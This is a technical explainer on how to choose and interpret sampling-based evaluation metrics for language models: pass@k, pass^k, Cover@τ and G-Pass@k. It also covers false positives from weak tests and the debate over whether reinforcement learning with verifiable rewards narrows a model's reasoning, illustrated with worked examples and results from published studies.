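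A reward model can in principle pick out a right answer that appears only once, but it makes mistakes, and each extra sample is another chance for a wrong answer to receive too high a score. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) analysed this for systems that draw N samples and submit k of them, the same setting as AlphaCode's but in different notation. They prove that neither voting nor choosing the highest reward is sure to improve as N grows, even when the reward model is accurate on average. Weighting the votes by reward does not fix voting, because a wrong answer with half the right answer's reward still wins if it appears more than twice as often.

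Di and colleagues' method, Best-of-Majority, first discards answers that appear rarely and then submits the k remaining answers with the highest rewards. This filters out rare wrong answers with inflated scores as well as common wrong answers with low scores. They prove that the method does not get worse as N grows, and it beat both alternatives in their experiments on mathematics. However, the first step also discards correct answers that appear rarely, which account for much of the rise in pass@k at large k.

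### Tests that accept wrong programs

A verifier accepts or rejects each candidate separately, so it can accept a right answer even if few candidates give it. But it can also accept a wrong candidate, which is called a false positive. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that false positives limit accuracy no matter how many samples a system draws.

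Take a system that draws programs until one passes its tests. Each program is right with probability p, and the tests accept every right program and a fraction f of the wrong ones. An attempt can end in three ways. The system accepts a right program with probability p, accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − p) × f, and otherwise tries again. A rejection does not change the odds for the next attempt, so the mix of right and wrong programs among those accepted is the same on every attempt. With unlimited attempts, accuracy on this problem reaches

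p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

and goes no higher. With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the limit is 0.3/0.37, or 81%. With p = 0.05, it is 34%. A better model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt beats both, and no amount of sampling lets them catch up. With oracle selection, all three would approach 100%.

To measure this, Stroebl and colleagues used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier for choosing programs. They counted a program as correct only if it also passed the many additional tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the EvalPlus project's extended versions of the two benchmarks. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

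One HumanEval problem is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded each number down to an integer. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the stricter ones. Other false positives mishandled an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

On both benchmarks, the weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Many of the weaker models could not match a single GPT-4o sample even with unlimited attempts. Much of this comes from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems analyzed, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

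Stroebl and colleagues also fitted a simple model to the results for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It treats 58% of the problems as easy, with a success probability of 0.87, and 42% as hard, with a success probability of 0.13. The original tests accept all right programs and 25% of wrong ones. These values give the following results for a system that stops at the first program to pass:

| Attempts allowed | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted | Right minus wrong |
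|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 44.9 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 47.2 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 46.1 |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 43.2 |

The last column shows the net benefit to a user if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good. It peaks at two attempts. By the third, the system has finished nearly all the easy problems, and on the hard ones it is more likely to accept a wrong program than a right one. If a wrong program did ten times as much harm, the user would be better off not using the system.

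In direct measurements, Stroebl and colleagues found that when the penalty for a false positive was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. With smaller penalties, the best number was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, and they could not explain why.

An ordinary pass@k score counts wrong programs that pass the tests along with right ones. In the fitted model, 88.3% of problems have a program, right or wrong, accepted by the original tests within three attempts. Under tests that catch every wrong program, pass@3 falls to 72.2%. Stricter tests such as EvalPlus's lower scores in the same way, by rejecting wrong programs that the original tests accepted. A system that could use only the original tests to choose a program would deliver a right one 67.2% of the time, because it sometimes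 stops at a wrong program before it reaches a right one, as in the SPoC example.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Math evaluations usually check only the final answer, so a solution can count as correct even if its reasoning is wrong. Lewkowycz and colleagues read a sample of Minerva's solutions and estimated that, when the model gave one solution per problem, 8% of those with the right final answer had faulty or incomplete reasoning. They then looked at problems that majority voting got wrong and for which only one of the 256 samples had the right answer. About 30% of those samples had faulty reasoning. After removing such false positives, they estimated pass@256 at above 68%, compared with 84.5% before.

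Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found the same pattern with later models. They sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-72B to 90 problems from AIME, a hard American competition, and compared pass@N with the accuracy of the solution that a reward model ranked highest. Pass@N was far higher when they checked only final answers, but its lead was much smaller when people also graded the reasoning. Part of the gap came from solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which a good selector should reject.

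False positives were more common on harder problems, and more common in general-purpose models than in models specialised for mathematics. The study did not include models that reason at length before they answer, so its rates may not apply to them.

Brown and colleagues found much less of this on the easier GSM8K problems. They read 105 solutions with the right final answer, and over 90% had valid reasoning. Even on problems where the model succeeded at most 10% of the time, 11 of the 12 solutions they could judge were valid. The other three in that group came from a problem whose answer key was wrong. Llama-3-8B sometimes gave the key's wrong answer, so with enough samples it got credit for the problem, while the larger Llama-3-70B never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts.

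Correct answers reached by luck inflate a score meant to measure whether the model can solve such problems, or what a better selector could recover. They inflate pass@k most, because one correct answer among the k candidates is enough for the problem to count as solved. Someone who needs only the final number may not care how the model reached it.

### When best-of-K comes close to delivered accuracy

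Brown and colleagues argue that when a tool can check every candidate automatically, a rise in coverage is a rise in performance. This is true of formal proofs, because in a language such as Lean, a program checks each step and accepts only valid proofs. Setting f to 0 in the formula for the limit gives 1 for any p above zero, so even a model that rarely succeeds can reach its full best-of-K accuracy, given enough attempts. Stroebl and colleagues agree, and class proof checkers as oracle verifiers. If a checker runs out of time on some valid proofs, the model usually just needs more attempts.

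The user still needs to state the right problem formally, because a checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement it was given, but not that the statement means what the user intended. Wang and colleagues, in their study of flawed reasoning, call translating ordinary mathematics into formal language a significant challenge.

Tests can also identify a correct candidate for code if they are thorough and the user has them. SWE-bench Lite's scoring tests include ones that developers wrote along with the fix, so someone with an unresolved issue would not have them yet. A user with the scoring tests would get the 56%, while the 43% system submitted one answer per issue without them. To beat 43%, a selector without the scoring tests would have to pick a correct edit for at least 77% of the issues where any of the 250 attempts is correct.

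The same arithmetic applies to cost comparisons. Brown and colleagues report that five attempts by the DeepSeek model resolved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7% for $51. The cheaper model resolves at least as many issues only if a selection method picks a correct edit at least 90% of the time when there is one. A random choice among the five would do so about 54% of the time.

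Brown and colleagues also found faults in the tests. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests could give different results on the same edit, so repeated attempts had extra chances to pass by luck. Leaving out those issues changed the results little. In CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, the tests rejected solutions listed as correct for 35 of the 122 problems the researchers could check. Some of those tests demanded one particular output where the problem allowed several. Rejecting correct solutions makes best-of-K accuracy too low.

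A user without tests can have a model write them, as AlphaCode does when it sorts programs into clusters. Stroebl and colleagues expect most deployed systems to depend on generated tests, since human-written ones are rarely available. Generated tests may reject correct programs as well as accept incorrect ones. The researchers suggest this could widen the gap between weak and strong models, though they did not measure it.

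## Choosing K, and what large values reward

Raising K changes what the score measures as well as how high it is, because problems the model rarely solves count for more. A problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts adds almost nothing to pass@1 but counts as 63% solved in pass@100.

### How the score grows

For a problem with success probability p, at least one of K independent samples is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K:

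| Success probability | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

If each independent sample solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of K samples solves it is about 63% to 65% when K equals 1/p, and about 95% when K is three times as large. Problems with a success probability well above 1/K therefore add almost their full weight to best-of-K accuracy, while those far below 1/K add very little. Raising K from 10 to 100 lowers this threshold from about 10% to about 1%.

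As K grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of problems with p above zero, because the chance of at least one correct output approaches 1 for those problems and stays at 0 for the rest. This limit means little for a language model, which normally gives every token, and therefore every correct output, some probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary would produce a correct solution. A decoder that excludes improbable tokens can make p exactly zero, but then the limit depends partly on the decoder's cutoff.

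Guessing becomes a practical problem long before that if the set of possible answers is small. The next table gives the scores of a system that ignores the question and picks an answer uniformly at random.

| Possible answers | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 32 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 94.4% | 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 28.8% | 66.2% | 96.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 9.5% |

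The last row applies to AIME, an American math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Even with that many possible answers, 1,024 uniform guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Models do not guess uniformly, so their scores from guessing can be higher or lower than those in the table.

*INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, leaves multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for this reason. Other papers include them. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports pass@32 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually come with four options. Its best model scored 84.85%. If the test used the four-option format, random guessing would have scored 99.99%. The models scored lower because they kept choosing the same wrong options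 on some questions. A higher pass@32 on such a test could mean that a model knows more science, or only that it spreads its guesses more widely.

### Pass@k as an average over levels of reliability

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, a score with an explicit reliability threshold. It is the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. Cover@0.8, for example, counts only problems on which at least 80% of the model's attempts succeed.

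They show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. The derivation takes four steps:

1. For one problem, let f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is 0 when p = 0, and its slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1).
2. The value of f at p is the area under its slope between 0 and p, so f(p) = ∫₀ᵖ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ.
3. The integral can run from 0 to 1 instead if the integrand includes a factor that is 1 when p ≥ τ and 0 otherwise.
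4. Averaging over problems turns that factor into the share of problems with p ≥ τ, which is Cover@τ.

The result is

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) add up to 1. For k = 1, they are equal at every τ, so pass@1 is the plain average of Cover@τ. For larger k, they are concentrated near τ = 0. At k = 10, thresholds below 0.1 get 65% of the weight and thresholds above 0.5 get only 0.1%. At k = 100, thresholds below 0.05 get 99.4%.

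Large values of k therefore favour rare successes. Raising a model's success probability on one problem from 0 to 0.1 adds 65 points to that problem's pass@10. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.1 points, although a user would no longer see failures on that problem.

Dragoi and colleagues illustrate the effect with two models. Model A has a success probability of 0.5 on every problem. Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others.

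| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pass@10 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Cover@0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cover@0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

For every k above 1, A has a higher pass@k than B but a lower pass^k. Both results are visible in the Cover@τ curves, where A leads by 0.5 up to τ = 0.5 and trails by 0.5 above it. These gaps cancel out, so pass@1 is equal. If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every τ, its pass@k is also at least as high at every k, because pass@k puts no negative weight on Cover@τ. The reverse does not hold, since A's pass@k is at least as high as B's at every k even though its Cover@τ is lower above τ = 0.5.

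### What happened on tasks with few answers

Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and several versions they had trained further. One of their tasks, from a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems called OMEGA, asks for probabilities, and its test set has only 30 possible answers. The original model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 samples per problem, but its Cover@τ fell sharply by τ = 0.2.

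On a harder version of the task, which differed from the training problems, the original model was well ahead of the trained ones at large k. It also led on Cover@τ for τ below 0.01, but its coverage had dropped steeply by τ = 0.025. Its lead at large k therefore came mostly from problems it solved less than once in 40 attempts.

The next table gives averages over the harder test sets of five OMEGA tasks. GRPO, GSPO and PPO are reinforcement learning algorithms, and KL-Cov is a variant designed to keep a model's outputs from becoming too uniform during training.

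| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 8.34% | 14.94% | 1.10% |
| GRPO | 17.86% | 22.66% | 11.98% |
| GSPO | 18.00% | 20.26% | 15.36% |
| PPO | 18.38% | 22.66% | 13.68% |
| KL-Cov | 28.34% | 33.58% | 23.34% |

The original model solved about 1 problem in 90 reliably. Although that figure and the 100% come from different test sets, they show that a perfect score at very large k guarantees little. The ranking of the trained models also depends on τ. GSPO and GRPO have almost equal pass@1 scores, but GSPO trails GRPO at τ = 0.2 and leads it at τ = 0.8.

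Cover@τ also has weaknesses. A uniform guesser with four options has a success probability of 0.25 on every question and would score 100% on Cover@0.2, so τ must be well above the guessing rate. Evaluators also have to estimate each success probability from a limited number of samples. With ten samples per problem, a model with a true success probability of 0.75 would get at least eight right 53% of the time, and would then appear to meet a threshold of 0.8. Like pass@k, Cover@τ usually checks only the final answer.

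### Do models lose abilities when training makes them more accurate?

Since 2025, much of the debate about large K has concerned reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In RLVR, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers or runs unit tests, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. RLVR usually raises pass@1, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes.

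Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare base models with the same models after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem. The RLVR-trained models led at small k, but the base models usually overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of scientific and mathematical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

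They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through GRPO training. Omni-MATH is a set of competition problems, 821 of which they kept for testing. MATH500 is a set of 500 easier problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
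| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On Omni-MATH, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by about 5 points, or 43 problems. Training made the model somewhat less like A and more like B in the two-model example. Yue and colleagues found more problems with success rates near 1 after training, but also more with a success rate of 0.

They conclude that current RLVR does not give models new reasoning abilities. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its RLVR-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model beat its base model at every k they tried. This is evidence that a high base score at large k does not by itself rule out improvement.

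The results are more mixed than the conclusion. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On the Omni-MATH test set, three beat the base model by 0.6 points or less and three scored below it. The clearest loss came with longer training.

A difference in temperature does not explain all of the loss either. RLVR makes outputs less varied, so Yue and colleagues raised the trained models' temperature until their outputs were about as varied as the base models'. This helped slightly at large k, but the base models still led.

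### The objection that base models reach right answers by wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that ordinary pass@k gives base models credit for flawed solutions. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its final answer and its chain of thought (CoT, the reasoning a model writes before its answer) are correct. The counting formula stays the same, but c is now the number of samples that meet both conditions.

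They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with its trained version and had another language model judge the reasoning in each solution several times. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead up to K = 1,024 on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data cutoff, so it could not have memorised their solutions.

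Wen and colleagues also give a reason to expect RLVR to improve reasoning, even though it rewards only final answers. GRPO scores each solution by subtracting the average reward for its group and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose 20% of solutions use sound reasoning, which leads to a right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use flawed reasoning, which does so 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the standard deviation is about 0.49. A sound solution then scores (0.9 − 0.42)/0.49 = 0.97 on average, and a flawed one scores (0.3 − 0.42)/0.49 = −0.24. Training therefore favours sound reasoning as long as it leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. This argument applies to the training problems and does not establish that the improvement will carry over to others.

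Random mistakes by the judge are unlikely to explain the gap at K = 1,024. The base model produced more flawed solutions, so if the judge sometimes accepted flawed solutions, drawing many samples would have helped the base model more. A consistent preference for the trained model's writing style could still have contributed to the gap. Training also brought no improvement on Minerva, and on two easier test sets the models differed little because the base model soon found valid solutions.

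Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some solutions themselves. On GSM8K word problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, the base model had valid reasoning in at least one solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On hard AIME problems, excluding those that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. So lucky guesses do not explain all of the base models' rare successes, but these samples are too small to show which model has valid reasoning for more problems.

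The programming results are harder to dismiss as guessing, because a random program will almost never pass a full set of unit tests. Yue and colleagues list the problems solved in part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The model solved 23 before RLVR and 20 after, including one it had previously missed. Weak tests can accept wrong programs, but a model cannot pass them by guessing the way it can guess a one-digit answer.

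### Evidence that training can add problems

Later work suggests that a trained model is probably not strictly limited to its base model's abilities. In *INFUSER*, the trained model scored higher than its base model at every k up to 128 on four mathematics test sets, but on BBEH, a set of general reasoning problems, the base model overtook it at k = 4. The same training can therefore expand the range of problems a model can solve in one area while narrowing it in another.

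*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a base model failed on all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model increasingly failed on others it had been able to solve. Part of the apparent gain could be luck. A model with a 0.002 probability of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256. A second experiment avoids this issue by comparing scores on whole benchmarks. Training only on problems on which all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

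Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, compared a 3-billion-parameter base model with two trained versions on problems from the AMC, another American competition. They counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Their percentages correspond to 34 problems that at least one model solved. Of these, the base model solved 30, the version trained with ordinary GRPO solved 26, and the version trained with AMIR-GRPO solved 32, including 3 that neither of the others solved. Those 3 are weak evidence of a new ability, since a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time. But the comparison suggests that the loss of coverage depends on the training method.

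One explanation for the losses is that training often produces no correct solutions to the hardest problems. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and writes eight solutions, all eight fail 85% of the time. Training then cannot reinforce the rare correct solution, and updates from other problems may make it even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that models benefit from more consistent outputs on easy problems but need to preserve variety on problems at the edge of their ability. It also argues that training mainly redistributes probability among solutions the model can already produce, unless it brings in solutions from elsewhere.

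*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) interprets the point where the two curves cross as evidence of how training has shifted success between problems, rather than as a fixed limit on what training can achieve. This interpretation fits the results best. A base model's lead at large k shows that the trained model has become less likely to succeed on some hard problems. It does not prove that RLVR can never teach a model to solve new problems, and if answers are easy to guess, the lead may not reflect an ability worth keeping. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (October 2026) still lists papers on both sides of the dispute. The largest models in the studies by Yue and Wen have 32 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

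Someone who needs one answer is still better off with the trained model, which is right 28.3% of the time on Omni-MATH, compared with 10.2% for the base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability. It describes citing a gain in pass@64 to defend a model trained for reliability as similar to gaming a reward.

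### When rare successes matter

A single output can understate what a model can do. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, note that a model may fail a hard question on one try but succeed given more. Dragoi's models A and B have the same pass@1, but a researcher looking for abilities to develop further would want to know that A can solve every problem.

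Training depends on rare successes. GRPO compares the solutions within a group, so if all eight solutions in a group fail, each gets a relative score of zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if all eight succeed. The share of problems that can contribute to training is pass@8 minus pass^8. If each solution has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight contains at least one success only 7.7% of the time.

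Researchers have tried to make these successes more frequent. Le, Nguyen and colleagues had models attempt three rephrased versions of each question along with the original. Before training, this reduced the share of questions on which all attempts received the same reward by 18.6 points for one model and 13.8 for another. Le, Hua and Chawla examined an existing method that adds the first half of a worked solution to the question as a hint. A model trained this way scored 27 points lower in pass@8 on its training questions without the hint. A high score with a hint is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will succeed without one.

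When search uses a reliable proof checker, a rise in pass@1000 may directly benefit the user even if pass@1 does not change.

Large K is also reasonable when an evaluator asks whether a model has a dangerous capability at all. Suppose an attacker wants a program that breaks into a computer system. If they can safely test each attempt on a copy of the system, they need only one success. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would produce a working program within 100 attempts 63% of the time. Reporting only the 1% would make the model look much safer than it is for that use.

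The argument for a large K is weaker when each attempt takes a lot of time or money, when failures alert the defender, or when the attacker cannot recognise a correct answer. For example, a person following instructions for a laboratory procedure may be unable to test a hundred versions. In that case, the evaluator should set K to the number of attempts that person could realistically make and check.

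A model that scores zero may still have the capability. A model with a 3% chance of success per attempt would fail 100 times in a row 4.8% of the time, so 100 failures are still barely compatible with that rate. At that rate, someone making 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. To rule out success probabilities above 0.1% with similar confidence, an evaluator would need about 3,000 consecutive failures.

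### Why some researchers stop at 32

In their paper on rephrased questions, Le and colleagues recommend k between 2 and 32 because very large values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a right answer, amplify noise, and make it harder to tell models apart. They stop at 32 themselves. Le, Hua and Chawla stop at 8 to limit the resources evaluation takes, and they draw only eight samples per problem, which makes their pass@8 estimates noisy.

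The concern about noise is easiest to see on a small test such as AIME, which has 30 problems a year. If an evaluator draws 128 samples for each problem and exactly one sample for a given problem is correct, that sample adds 3.3 points to pass@128 but only 0.03 points to pass@1. One lucky guess or one mistake in the answer key can therefore noticeably change the score at large k.

A large K makes models harder to tell apart only when the problems are not too hard. Two models with success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 per sample are 40 points apart at K = 1, but both score almost 100% at K = 100. On harder problems, where the probabilities might be 0.001 and 0.01, the gap grows from less than 1 point at K = 1 to 54 points at K = 100.

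*Guided-RLVR* (2026) varies K with the benchmark. It uses 128 for AIME and AMC, which have few, very hard problems, and 16 for two sets of 500 moderately difficult ones. The paper explains that small values would not show how many of the hardest problems a method can solve at all. A large K makes sense for hard problems, but it calls for caution when there are few of them, because each rare success then has more influence on the average.

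A limit of 32 is therefore a reasonable default for comparing models on problems of moderate difficulty, but guessing can still inflate scores. With four possible answers, a random guesser already scores 44% at K = 2. With 30 possible answers, it scores 66% at K = 32. On formal proofs, where guessing almost never works and a checker can confirm each success, there is little reason to stop at 32 if the user has the resources to run more attempts.

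## Measuring whether a system succeeds every time

Best-of-K accuracy requires only one success per problem, and top-1 accuracy is an average over problems, so neither shows whether a system solves the same problem on every run. Someone who needs the same report every morning needs scores that measure consistency directly.

### Pass^k

Pass^k, read as "pass hat k", is the chance that all k independent attempts at a problem succeed, averaged over problems. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to test customer service agents, language models that talk to a customer and act by calling tools. A second language model played the customer, who might, for example, want to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair. An attempt succeeded if the company's database ended up in the one correct state and the agent had given the customer all the necessary information.

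Like pass@k, the estimate for one problem uses the number of successes, c, in n runs. It is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, or 0 if c is smaller than k.

If a system succeeds in 3 of 10 runs and k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs of runs. Both runs succeed in 3 pairs, exactly one succeeds in 21, and both fail in the other 21. Pass^2 counts only the pairs in which both runs succeed, so it is 3/45, or 0.067. Pass@2 also counts the 21 pairs with one success, so it is 24/45, or 0.533.

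The best agent in the τ-bench paper, built on GPT-4o, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had a success probability of 0.61, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so the agent must have solved some tasks almost every time. Like pass@k, pass^k has to be computed for each problem before averaging. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so much of the variation between runs probably came from the customer's wording.

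Pass^k reverses the pass@k order of Dragoi's models A, which solves every problem half the time, and B, which always solves the same half of the problems:

| k | A, pass@k | A, pass^k | B, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 6.3% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 50% |

A company that handles each problem once would see the same number of failures from either model. With B, it could learn which problems to give to a person, whereas A could fail on any problem. Pass^k is also a weighted average of Cover@τ, with weights kτ^(k−1), so at k = 10, thresholds above 0.9 get 65% of the weight.

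### Why a few runs are not enough

Suppose a system succeeds in 8 of 10 runs on one task. The pass^8 estimate is C(8, 8) / C(10, 8), which is 1/45 or 2.2%. If the true success probability is 0.8, the true pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The formula is still unbiased, as this table for a success probability of 0.8 shows:

| Successes in 10 runs | Probability | Estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |
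| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| Average | | 16.8% |

The estimate is correct on average, but only 9 successes, which gives 20%, produces a result close to the true value. The standard deviation of the estimate for one task is 0.37 with 8 runs, 0.30 with 10 and 0.11 with 40. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise, so ten runs per task may be enough to score a whole benchmark but still give very little information about any one task.

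Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates, on average, the probability that all k runs succeed. If the true success probability is 0.8 and k = 8, the correct value is 0.8⁸, or about 16.8%. Observing 8 successes in ten runs would give exactly this value, but the average estimate across repeated sets of ten runs is 28.7%. The equivalent shortcut for pass@k has the opposite bias and makes a system look less capable than it is.

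*Don't Pass@k* (2025) notes that the formula for pass^k also assumes independent trials. If an evaluator starts all ten runs during the same server fault, they may all fail, and the ten results then give little more information than one.

### Thresholds between one success and all

Pass@k requires one success in k attempts and pass^k requires k. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed G-Pass@k to cover the cases in between. An evaluator picks a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and the score is the chance that at least τ × k of the k attempts succeed, rounding up to a whole number of attempts. The estimate for one problem adds up the chances of drawing each acceptable number of successes:

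G-Pass@k at threshold τ = Σ_j C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), for j from ⌈τk⌉ to k

With 6 successes in 10 runs and k = 4, there are 210 possible sets of four runs:

| Successes required out of 4 | Threshold τ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.25 or lower | 99.5% |
| At least 2 | 0.5 | 88.1% |
| At least 3 | 0.75 | 45.2% |
| All 4 | 1 | 7.1% |

The first row is pass@4 and the last is pass^4. Liu and colleagues summarize the scores by averaging those for thresholds above one half, and call the result mG-Pass@k. Here, averaging 45.2% and 7.1% gives 26.2%. As k grows, G-Pass@k approaches Cover@τ, because the share of successful attempts converges to the success probability.

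The choice of threshold can decide which model comes first. Liu and colleagues ran models 48 times on each problem in a set of competition and exam mathematics and used k = 16. These are two of the models they tested in 2024:

| Model | Greedy decoding | At least 8 of 16 | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.7% | 47.3% | 39.6% | 29.0% |
| Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 | 41.6% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |

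The Qwen model is 10 points ahead with greedy decoding but 4 points behind when all 16 attempts must succeed. It is still the slightly better choice for someone who can tolerate a quarter of the attempts failing.

### Agents on repeated runs in 2026

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent built on GPT-4o could reproduce the results of published papers from their code. On the hardest version of the tasks, the agent scored 22.2% on pass@1, 31.1% on pass@3 and 8.9% on pass^3. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the gap between the scores remains.

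In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%. On the other 42% or so, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

To test whether the inconsistency came partly from random sampling, they then made decoding deterministic for three smaller models. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three still did worse on pass^3 than on single runs. Deterministic decoding cannot make an agent repeat itself exactly if the computer it operates responds slightly differently each time.

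Other changes had clearer effects. The table gives pass^3 for three larger models:

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries after failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

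Claude's was the only statistically significant drop after cosmetic changes. Clearer instructions raised GPT-5's score by 12 points, which suggests that the agent had often done something reasonable that the checker didn't accept. But Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used the evaluation script to write those instructions, and a user who doesn't know exactly what the checker accepts could not write them as well.

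*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 97 tasks in industrial data analysis. For example, an agent has to check whether a measuring gauge is precise enough, and stop or change course if it isn't. With three attempts per task, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% across the models, and pass^3 from 10% to 29%.

Unlike the computer-use scores, these scores are low mainly because the models failed the same tasks on every attempt. A pass@3 of 23% to 37% means that each model failed 63% to 77% of the tasks on all three attempts. Many of the failures came from continuing an analysis after a check had ruled it out. On the 18 tasks that required a change of course, 11 of the 13 models did not succeed on all three attempts at any task, and the best model did so on two. Pass^k alone cannot distinguish a model that always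 fails from one that sometimes fails, so evaluators should also report pass@k or the full distribution of successes.

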